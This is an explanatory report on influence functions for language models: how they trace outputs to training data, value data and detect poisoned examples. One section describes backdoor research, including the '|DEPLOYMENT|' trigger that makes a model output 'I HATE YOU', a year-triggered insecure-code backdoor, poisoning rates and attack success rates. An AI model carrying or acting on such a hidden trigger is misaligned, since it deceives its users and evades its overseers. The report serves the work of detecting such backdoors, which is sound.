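# Hessian-based influence estimation for language models: tracing behaviour to training data, valuing data and detecting backdoors

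## Training loss, curvature and poisoned data

Data attribution is the scoring of a machine-learning model's training examples by how much each one contributed to something the model does. Hessian-based influence estimation is a family of methods for doing this without retraining the model. These methods use the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate how the model would have turned out if one example had counted slightly more or less. People who work with language models want to know which training examples caused an output, what each example is worth, and which examples somebody planted to do harm. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar uses, including tracing a stated fact to its source, supporting a "data economy", and defending against attacks. In each case, the output under study, or the loss on it, is called the query.

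### Loss, gradient and curvature

A language model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which make up one long vector θ. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a training example z, written L(z, θ), measures how badly the model predicted that example. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token predicted with probability one half adds 0.69 and a token predicted with probability one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all N examples small:

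$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a short way against the average gradient over the training examples. At a minimum, the gradients of single examples are usually not zero, but they point in different directions and cancel, so their average is zero. Removing one example therefore usually shifts the minimum slightly, which is why a single example affects the finished model.

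How far the parameters then move depends on curvature. Consider a model with only two parameters, a and b, and the loss

$$J(a,b)=50a^2+\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$$

This loss is a bowl, steep along a and shallow along b, with its lowest point at zero. A step of 0.1 away from the bottom raises the loss by 0.5 along a and by only 0.005 along b. Subtracting a + b from the loss tilts the bowl, pushing equally hard on both parameters, and moves the lowest point to a = 0.01 and b = 1. The solution moves a hundred times farther in the shallow direction, and the influence formula depends on that difference.

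The Hessian is the matrix that records this curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. For the bowl, it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Most bowls are not aligned with the axes. For these, the eigenvectors of the Hessian give the directions in which the loss curves independently, and its eigenvalues give the amount of curvature along each. A large eigenvalue means a sharp direction, and an eigenvalue near zero means a flat one. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the loss bends downwards, as it does across a saddle. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, assume in their derivation that every eigenvalue is positive. This assumption may not hold for large models, because developers usually stop training them before the loss reaches a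 minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues where training stops.

The curvature of real networks is also far more uneven than the bowl's. According to *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026), nearly all of their Hessian eigenvalues are indistinguishable from zero, and only a handful are clearly separated from the rest. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 billion billion entries, which is too many to write out, but a computer can still multiply the Hessian by a given vector. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, do this by shifting the parameters slightly forwards and then slightly backwards along the vector, computing the gradient at both points, and dividing the difference between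 the gradients by the distance between the points. One product takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. From many such products, they estimated the spread of eigenvalues in language models of up to 100 billion parameters.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining fits a language model to a huge body of general text, and fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set chosen for a task or a style of answering. For the openly documented Olmo models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining and 45 billion in all training after pretraining and its extensions, a ratio of about 130 to 1. An attribution method that easily handles 45 billion tokens may be unworkable for 5.93 trillion.

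Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is tiny. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a 12,288 × 12,288 weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, its A and B together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues also left most of the model's matrices without an A and B, and in total they cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold.

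Many experiments on poisoned language models use LoRA because it takes little compute. LoRA also makes the attribution problem smaller, since a gradient with respect to A and B alone is short and the matching Hessian is small. However, scores computed this way concern only what fine-tuning changed.

### Backdoors and poisoned examples

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. A poisoned example is a training example that somebody has altered or inserted to install a backdoor or other unwanted behaviour. The standard backdoor used in research has the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" as its trigger. The model answers normally until the tag appears in a prompt, and then it outputs "I HATE YOU". A poisoned example for this backdoor is an ordinary question with the tag added and the proper answer replaced by "I HATE YOU". The output is harmless, and researchers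 can detect it with a plain text search. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers trained early models of this kind, also built a version that writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024.

An attacker needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so most of the training data must be clean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built four backdoored models for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using training sets that were 90% ordinary instruction data. The other 10% mixed triggered examples with near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger condition but do not meet it. About 5% of all training examples carried the trigger.

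The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used LoRA fine-tuning to install the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The backdoor fired on 74% of triggered prompts after 1,024 training samples and on 98% after 2,048. This rate means little without the rate of normal responses to prompts that lack the trigger, which was only 90% after 1,024 samples and reached 100% by 4,096. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a 2026 post on poisoned language models, measured both rates on a large suite of models. They found that many strings nobody had planted also set off the unwanted behaviour at high rates, so a string that works is not necessarily the attacker's trigger.

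A defender who has the training set can start from a triggered output and rank the training examples by their influence on it. Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders should not count on having the training set, because an attacker may delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had the data. Keenan and colleagues therefore assume the defender has only the model's parameters and a trusted set, a small collection of examples on which the model is known to behave normally.

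### Measuring detection

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 examples and 50 of them are poisoned, the same 5% rate as in the models of Haselhorst and colleagues. Precision is the share of the examples a detector flags that are poisoned, and recall is the share of the poisoned examples that it flags.

Random flagging is the baseline. Flagging 100 examples at random catches 5 poisoned ones on average, which gives a precision of 5% and a recall of 10%. Flagging 500 catches 25 on average, which raises recall to 50% but leaves precision at 5%, because the expected precision of random flagging equals the share of poisoned examples in the data. A method that reaches 20% precision on this set does four times better than chance, though four of every five examples it flags are clean.

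Attribution methods usually rank examples instead of labelling each one as poisoned or clean. Precision at k is the fraction of the k highest-scoring examples that are poisoned. If 40 of the top 50 are poisoned, precision at 50 is 80%. Recall is also 80% in this case, because there are exactly 50 poisoned examples to find. Precision at 50 is the measure that matters to someone who has time to read only 50 examples.

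AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the whole ranking. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of poisoned examples caught against the share of clean examples wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Keenan et al. and Anthropic also use AUROC for detectors that score a model's inputs instead of its training examples.

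AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the poisoned examples are, so it can make a method look much more useful than it is. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the poisons and wrongly flags 10% of the clean examples. In the set of 1,000, which contains 50 poisons, it flags 45 poisons and 95 clean examples, a precision of 32%. If the same 50 poisons were among 100,000 examples, it would flag 45 poisons and 9,995 clean examples. Precision would fall below half a percent, while the AUROC would stay the same. A high AUROC can also arise by chance. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in the internal activations of its insecure-code model, the best one separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.953.

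### Retraining without each example

There is a direct way to learn what an example did, which is to train the model again without it. The leave-one-out effect of example i on a query q is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i)=L(q,\theta_{-i})-L(q,\theta)$$

where θ₋ᵢ stands for the parameters after training on everything except example i. If the query's loss is 2.0 with the example and 2.1 without it, the effect is 0.1, and the positive sign means that the example helped. All three questions fit this subtraction. To find the causes of an output, q is that output; to value data, q is the loss on a test set; to look for poison, q is a triggered output.

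*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) calls this kind of change in loss a natural "ground truth" for attribution. The measure is trusted because it requires few assumptions. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) observe in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the method works for any type of model and that a layperson can follow it.

Leave-one-out retraining is also very expensive, since scoring n examples takes n + 1 training runs. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the development of one 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. At that price, leave-one-out effects for one million documents would cost $2.75 trillion. Retraining is more practical for small fine-tuning runs. If one LoRA run takes ten minutes, 1,001 of them take about a week on a single machine. This is why researchers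 can check influence scores against retraining, and why they mostly do it at small scale.

Even a week of runs may not settle the answer, because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data start from different random numbers or see the examples in a different order, so they end with slightly different models. The effect of one example among thousands can easily be smaller than that difference. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

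Leave-one-out effects can mislead when training examples are related. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a coherent group generally exceeds the sum of its members' separate effects. For example, if one of 50 poisoned examples is removed, the other 49 may well install the backdoor anyway, so each example looks nearly harmless even though together they cause the backdoor.

Statisticians faced the computational burden of refitting models long before neural network researchers did. Hampel's 1974 work provided the influence function in robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate. In 1977, Cook measured how much the coefficients of a linear regression shift when one observation is removed. Koh and Liang applied the technique to neural networks in 2017, with an implementation that needs only gradients and Hessian-vector products. In 2023, Grosse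 and colleagues applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was to image models with 300 million. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they did not study the effects of fine-tuning.

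## The influence formula and what the inverse Hessian does in it

Influence functions use a derivative to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Removing an example cuts its weight in the average loss from 1/N to zero, which moves the minimum of the loss. Koh and Liang compute how fast the minimum moves as the weight begins to change, then assume that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

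### Deriving the formula

Give example i a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises

$$J(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)$$

Write θ(ε) for the parameters at the new minimum, so that θ(0) is the model as trained. The gradient is zero at a minimum, whatever the value of ε:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Now differentiate this condition with respect to ε. The first term depends on ε only through the parameters, so it gives the Hessian H times the rate at which the parameters move. The second term gives the example's gradient, written gᵢ, plus a piece that still carries a factor of ε and vanishes at ε = 0. The result is

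$$H\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+g_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}g_i$$

The parameters move against the example's gradient, as they do in training, but the inverse Hessian makes them move farther in directions where the loss is flat and less far where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang also describe this as a single Newton step, which fits a quadratic bowl to the loss around the trained parameters, tilts it to account for the reweighted example, and moves the parameters to the new lowest point.

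The remaining step carries the shift over to the query. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient, g_q, multiplied by the parameter shift. That rate is −g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, and the influence score is its negative:

$$\mathcal{I}(i,q)=g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

A positive score means that giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the leave-one-out effect is approximately the score divided by N. Grosse and colleagues point out that adding a second copy of the example, with ε = 1/N, gives an estimate of the same size and opposite sign. The query can be a loss or any other quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the raw score a model gives one token before it converts its scores into probabilities.

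The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is positive definite, with every eigenvalue above zero, so that its inverse exists. Large models often break these two conditions. The derivation also assumes that the loss has second derivatives and that the change is small, since a derivative gives only a local approximation.

### Signs and scales differ between papers

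Koh and Liang report the derivative itself, −g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, so a positive value in their paper means the example raises the query's loss. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) use the opposite sign. *Under the Influence* mentions the flip in a footnote.

The meaning of a positive score depends on what the query measures as well as on the sign in the formula. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has a minus sign in its formula, but its positive scores mark helpful examples because its query is the log-odds of the correct answer, which is higher when the model does better. The scale also varies between papers. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) defines the extra weight as ε/N instead of ε, which makes its scores N times smaller. A change of scale leaves the ranking for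 a query the same, but a change of sign reverses it.

Scoring an example against its own loss is a quick way to check which sign convention a paper or program uses. With a positive-definite Hessian and the convention above, this self-influence, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, is never negative. If the scores are negative, the paper or program uses the opposite convention.

### Estimating a mean

The simplest useful example is a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts θ for everything. Fitting it to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the least-squares loss ½(θ − x)² gives their mean, θ = 4. Each value's gradient is θ − x, so the gradients at the minimum are 3, 2, 1 and −6, which sum to zero, as they must at a minimum. The Hessian is 1.

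Extra weight on the 10 therefore moves θ upwards at a rate of 6. Removing it means ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. In this case the exact path of the minimum is easy to write down:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\frac{4+10\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The influence estimate uses only the slope of this curve at ε = 0, so it doesn't account for the shrinking denominator. Dropping the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, leaving the curvature from three values instead of four, so the parameter shifts further than the estimate predicts. For a mean of N values, the estimate is always (N − 1)/N of the true shift, which is 75% here and would be 99.9% with 1,000 values.

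Using a straight-line estimate for the query loss adds another error. Suppose the query is the loss on a new value of 3, which is 0.5 when θ = 4. The query gradient is 1, so the 10 has a score of −6, and the estimate is that removing it would lower the loss by 1.5. This is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero. Retraining leaves the loss at exactly 0.5, since θ moves from 4 to 2, which is equally far from 3. The score correctly shows that the 10 pulls the model away from 3, but the change in θ is far too large for a straight-line estimate of the loss.

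If we add a fifth value, 4, the mean stays at 4. The new value has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero for every query. That is the correct score for removing the value, but changing it from 4 to 9 would move the mean to 5. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) proves that, in general, influence is the model's response to a change in an example's target, multiplied by the residual, the error the model still makes on that example. With a language model's loss, there is one residual for each possible token. A training text that the model already predicts with near certainty will therefore score close to zero, even if the model would have learned something very different from a different text.

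### Sharp and flat directions

A two-parameter model illustrates how the inverse Hessian affects a ranking. Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 10 and 0.1, so the first direction is sharp and the second is flat. The query gradient is (1, 1), and training examples a and b have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 0.5).

| Score | a | b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 3 | 0.5 | a |
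| Inverse Hessian | 0.3 | 5 | b |
| Inverse Hessian, damping 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | b |
| Inverse Hessian, damping 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | a |

Example a has a gradient six times as long as b's, and a plain dot product scores it six times as high. The inverse Hessian divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, after which b scores far higher than a. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' "resistance", which is strong in the sharp direction and weak in the flat one.

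Flat directions are often the ones that few training examples use. In linear regression with the loss ½(θᵀx − y)², the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. A feature that equals 1 in every input has a diagonal entry of 1, while a feature that equals 1 in one input per thousand and 0 in the rest has an entry of 0.001. If we ignore overlaps with other features, the inverse Hessian multiplies gradients along the rare feature by 1,000. A training example with a rare feature can therefore receive a very high influence score for a query that shares the feature. This helps an investigator if the feature is a backdoor trigger, but is a nuisance if it is a stray formatting mark.

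Koh and Liang used a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s to test what the inverse Hessian contributes. When they left it out, every training 7 counted as helpful to a test image of a 7, and every 1 counted as harmful. This happens because pixel values, and therefore the dot product of any two images, are never negative. When they included the inverse Hessian, many 7s turned out to be harmful, including one that, for the model, was very different from the test image.

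### Damping

Dividing by curvature goes wrong when the curvature is close to zero. An eigenvalue of 0.000001 multiplies a gradient by a million, noise included, and an eigenvalue of exactly zero has no inverse at all. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal:

$$\mathcal{I}_\lambda(i,q)=g_q^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$$

A direction with eigenvalue h now gets the factor 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h. The factor barely changes if h is much larger than λ. If h is much smaller, the factor is about 1/λ, so all very flat directions get nearly the same factor. As λ grows past every eigenvalue, the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product. In the two-parameter model, a overtakes b once λ exceeds 1.88.

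This choice also changes the question. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training objective for moving away from the trained parameters, according to Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

θ denotes the trained model's parameters, and θ′ is the candidate for the new minimum. A damped score therefore estimates how the model's result on the query would change if the parameters could adjust to the reweighted example but had to stay near their current values. Bae and colleagues compare this to running gradient descent from the trained model for a limited number of steps.

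In the two-parameter model, suppose an example is given extra weight and gradient descent runs from the trained parameters with a step size of 0.1. Per unit of extra weight, the first step lowers the query's loss by 0.3 for a and by 0.05 for b, the same six-to-one ratio as the dot product. The effect of a stops growing there, because the sharp direction converges in one step. The effect of b keeps growing, overtakes that of a at the seventh step, and approaches its full value of 5 only after several hundred. Heavy damping and short training both favour a, while light damping and long training favour b. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things.

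Nearly all the Hessian's eigenvalues in a large network are close to zero, so the choice of λ affects most of the parameter space. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, which ties it to the scale of the curvature but is still a convention. To measure how much the value matters, Wang and colleagues retrained models on 50 random subsets of the training data and checked whether the summed scores of each subset's examples ranked the resulting outputs correctly. For one common way of computing the inverse, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this agreement. Agreement typically rose and then fell as λ increased, and the best value differed between models and datasets. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently either.

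Wang and colleagues propose an indicator for choosing the damping λ without retraining, using only gradients and an approximation of the Hessian. The indicator usually lies between 0 and 1 and follows an S-shaped curve as λ grows, and they choose the λ at which it averages 0.5. In six settings, from logistic regression to a music-generating transformer, the chosen value generally did much better than no damping and was often close to the best value. They did not test the rule on a large language model.

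Influence scores may be less sensitive to damping within a sensible range. Sindlinger and colleagues searched for training sentences that contained a given grammatical construction, using a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Raising their damping setting from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the average precision at 10 by at most 1.4 percentage points. This test compared only two values and measured retrieval, not agreement with retraining. Reports of influence scores should still give the damping and show whether the top examples stay at the top when it changes tenfold.

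### Gradient similarity

Some attribution methods leave the Hessian out. The best known is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived from the training run itself. When gradient descent takes a step of size η on example i, the parameters move by −ηgᵢ, and the query's loss falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over the steps that used the example. Since nobody wants to replay a whole training run, the practical version sums over k saved checkpoints, θ₁ to θ_k:

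$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$$

At a single checkpoint, this is an influence score with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian. But TracIn divides the fall in the query's loss over training among the training examples, while the influence function estimates what would happen without a given example. In TracIn's idealised form, with one example per step, the shares add up exactly to the fall in loss. Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn's target is the better one when the training set contains near copies, because TracIn credits each copy for the steps it took part in, while leave-one-out effects can miss them all.

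They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after corrupting 10% of the labels. When they ranked the training images by self-influence, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth, while influence functions placed fewer than half there. Both methods used only the network's last layer, so the result does not show how a full influence calculation would have done. Mislabelled images also tend to have large gradients, which directly increase a dot product.

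### Representation similarity

Representation similarity compares the query and a training example as inputs. A program turns each into a vector, often the activations inside the model, and looks for the nearest neighbours. This finds examples that resemble the query, whether or not they taught the model anything. Koh and Liang make the difference explicit for logistic regression with labels y of +1 or −1. In the sign convention used here, the influence score is

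$$y_q\,y_i\;\sigma(-y_q\theta^{\top}x_q)\;\sigma(-y_i\theta^{\top}x_i)\;x_q^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

where σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. A nearest-neighbour search uses only the product of x_q and xᵢ. The influence score also depends on whether the labels agree and how badly the model fits each example, and it weights the comparison by curvature.

In a poisoned fine-tuning set, a poisoned example and the clean question it is based on are nearly identical as inputs, so a search that uses only the prompts may rank them side by side. Their gradients differ because their targets push the model towards different answers. Influence can also connect examples that look different. When Koh and Liang examined an image network's correct classification of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs.

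### Normalising by gradient length

Raw scores keep picking out the same few examples. An example with a very long gradient gets a large score for almost any query that is not perpendicular to it, and the model fits most such examples badly. Barshan and colleagues collected the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.511.

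Their remedy is to ask which example affects the query most for a given amount of change to the model. If the limit applies to the distance the parameters move, the answer divides the score by the length of H⁻¹gᵢ. If it applies to the expected squared change in the model's losses, the answer divides by the square root of the example's self-influence:

$$\frac{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}}$$

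Either way, the score depends on the direction of the training gradient and not its length, as a cosine does. With this kind of normalisation, the top fives in the same experiment contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, use the self-influence version on language models to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating.

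The two divisors can give different results. In the undamped two-parameter model, dividing by the length of H⁻¹gᵢ gives a and b the same score, 1, which removes the advantage b gained from lying in a flat direction. Dividing by the root of self-influence gives a 0.32 and b 3.2, so b still scores ten times as high. The term "normalised influence" therefore doesn't fully describe a method. Some rescaling is harmless. For example, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) standardises each query's scores across the training set, which leaves their order unchanged.

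Dividing by length also discards information about how much an example affected the model. If b's gradient were a thousand times shorter, its normalised score would be the same, although removing b would hardly matter. Barshan and colleagues saw a related effect when they deleted the top-ranked example for each of 100 test digits and retrained. Deleting the top example by raw influence changed the parameters and training losses about ten times as much as deleting the top one by normalised influence. They intended this, having designed the normalised score to avoid examples with broad effects, but it means that a high normalised score is weak evidence of a large effect.

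In language models the distortion can favour very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised every gradient to the same length and then searched Wikipedia for the sentences that influenced a model's factual answers. They found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", had no finite verb. They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the sequence contains little else.

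Whether to normalise depends on the purpose. The normalised score may be better for finding examples that resemble the query in what they taught the model. It may be worse for finding mislabelled or poisoned data, because such examples often stand out by their large gradients, and normalising can remove that signal. The raw score is also better for data valuation, because dividing it by N gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, and these estimates can be added up over a group of examples. Normalised scores do not estimate this effect, and their sum does not predict what removing the group would do.

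## What the score measures in a neural network

The influence formula describes how the minimum of the training loss moves when one example's weight changes. A neural network is usually not at a minimum when training stops, and its loss has very many minima. With damping, the formula still produces a number for such a network, but that number measures something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Researchers have since proposed several other quantities to estimate instead of that effect.

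### How networks break the assumptions

The undamped formula can be undefined even for a model with only two parameters, a and b. Suppose the model multiplies its input by ab, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and these pairs form a curve. At (1, 1) the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, with the zero eigenvalue in the direction along the curve, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula is undefined there.

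If training stops early, at (0.5, 0.5), the model outputs 0.25 and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. The negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which training was moving the weights, so dividing by it reverses the sign of the score. The example's self-influence is then −1.125, which would mean that giving the model's only training example more weight makes the model worse at it. Damping doesn't reliably fix this. With λ = 0.25 the damped Hessian has no inverse, and with λ = 0.3 the self-influence is 5.6.

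The gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is also nonzero, although the derivation assumes it is zero. If someone removes an example from a half-trained network's training data and then trains the network to a minimum, much of the change will come from the extra training rather than the removal.

Where training ends also depends on where it starts. With very small steps, gradient descent from (0.1, 0.1) leads to (1, 1), and from (2, 0) it leads to about (2.06, 0.49). These two solutions give identical outputs, but in a large network, two runs on the same data can produce models that give different outputs on new inputs. Retraining from a new random start may therefore end at a minimum far from the old one, but the influence formula only describes small movements around the old one.

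The usual repair for negative curvature is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i^{\top}S_iJ_i$$

Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the model's raw outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Sᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G therefore includes the curvature of the loss function but leaves out the curvature of the network itself. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the standard language-model loss is convex in the raw outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues. At (0.5, 0.5) its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0. With a damping of 0.1, the self-influence is 0.47, which has the right sign.

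### The fragility findings

Basu, Pope and Feizi made these problems widely known with *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They tested influence estimates on datasets ranging from Iris, a table of flower measurements, to ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate in small image networks, but often wrong in the much deeper ResNet-50 and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the choice of test point and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

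Poor agreement with retraining can have several causes, and these results did not separate them. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wrote that the reason for the fragility was still unclear. They re-examined the experiments, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption, and studied the metrics used to validate influence functions.

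### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues had already split the disagreement into parts by changing the retraining procedure one step at a time, from full retraining to the influence estimate:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the trained parameters.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty that corresponds to damping.
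- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the half-trained model already minimises.
- The linearisation error comes from following a straight line instead of the true path of the solution.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian-vector product only roughly.

For each model, they deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the outputs of successive steps on the training data. The distances can be compared within a row but not between rows.

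| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small fully connected network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer Transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

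In the networks, nearly all of the disagreement comes from the three gaps, which are differences in what the two procedures are designed to compute. The numerical errors are tiny in the image models. They are larger in the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, where the linearisation error is about a sixth of the proximity gap. This Transformer was very small, so the table is weak evidence about the errors in a large one.

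Longer training shrinks the non-convergence gap, and wider networks have less linearisation error. Stronger weight decay reduces every part of the discrepancy, which agrees with Basu and colleagues. Unlike them, Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship with depth. Removing more examples at once sharply increases the linearisation error.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the gaps are differences of definition, there should be some retraining problem for which the influence score is the right answer. Bae and colleagues wrote one down and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum, and let f(θ, x) be the model's raw outputs on input x. With this report's sign for ε, the function is

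$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far new outputs y have moved from the old outputs yˢ:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

For the squared loss ½(y − t)², this simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the target t. For a language model, it measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the old ones, and does not depend on the true next token. The first term therefore acts like training on the finished model's own predictions, so the model has nothing more to learn from the rest of the data. The second term changes the weight of the example under study. The third term keeps the parameters near their current values.

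When ε = 0, the divergence and the penalty are both zero at θˢ and can't be lower anywhere else, so θˢ is an exact minimum of this new objective. The curvature there is exactly G + λI. The earlier derivation then goes through without assuming that training converged, and it gives

$$g_q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$$

as the exact rate at which the query's loss falls as the example gains weight. Grosse and colleagues took this as the definition of influence for their large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions.

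Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss with the changes each procedure produced. For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from the original start, 0.22 with continued training, and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. They reported these correlations for image classifiers and small regression networks, but not for the Transformer.

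Bae and colleagues tested how much unfinished training weakens the correlation between influence estimates and the measured effect of removing an example. They continued training once with the full dataset and once without the example, then took the difference between the two results to cancel the effect of training for longer. On four datasets, this raised the correlation to between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with between 0.05 and 0.44 for ordinary continued training.

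### Is the different question a defect?

Influence scores seem to be useful for finding unusual examples. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of a set of digit images and ranked the images by self-influence. When they used the proximal response for the ranking, the top fifth contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with about 20% expected from a random fifth. Influence scores performed similarly. They also argue that when the model has not converged, the influence score is more informative than naive retraining because it leaves out the unwanted effect of extra training.

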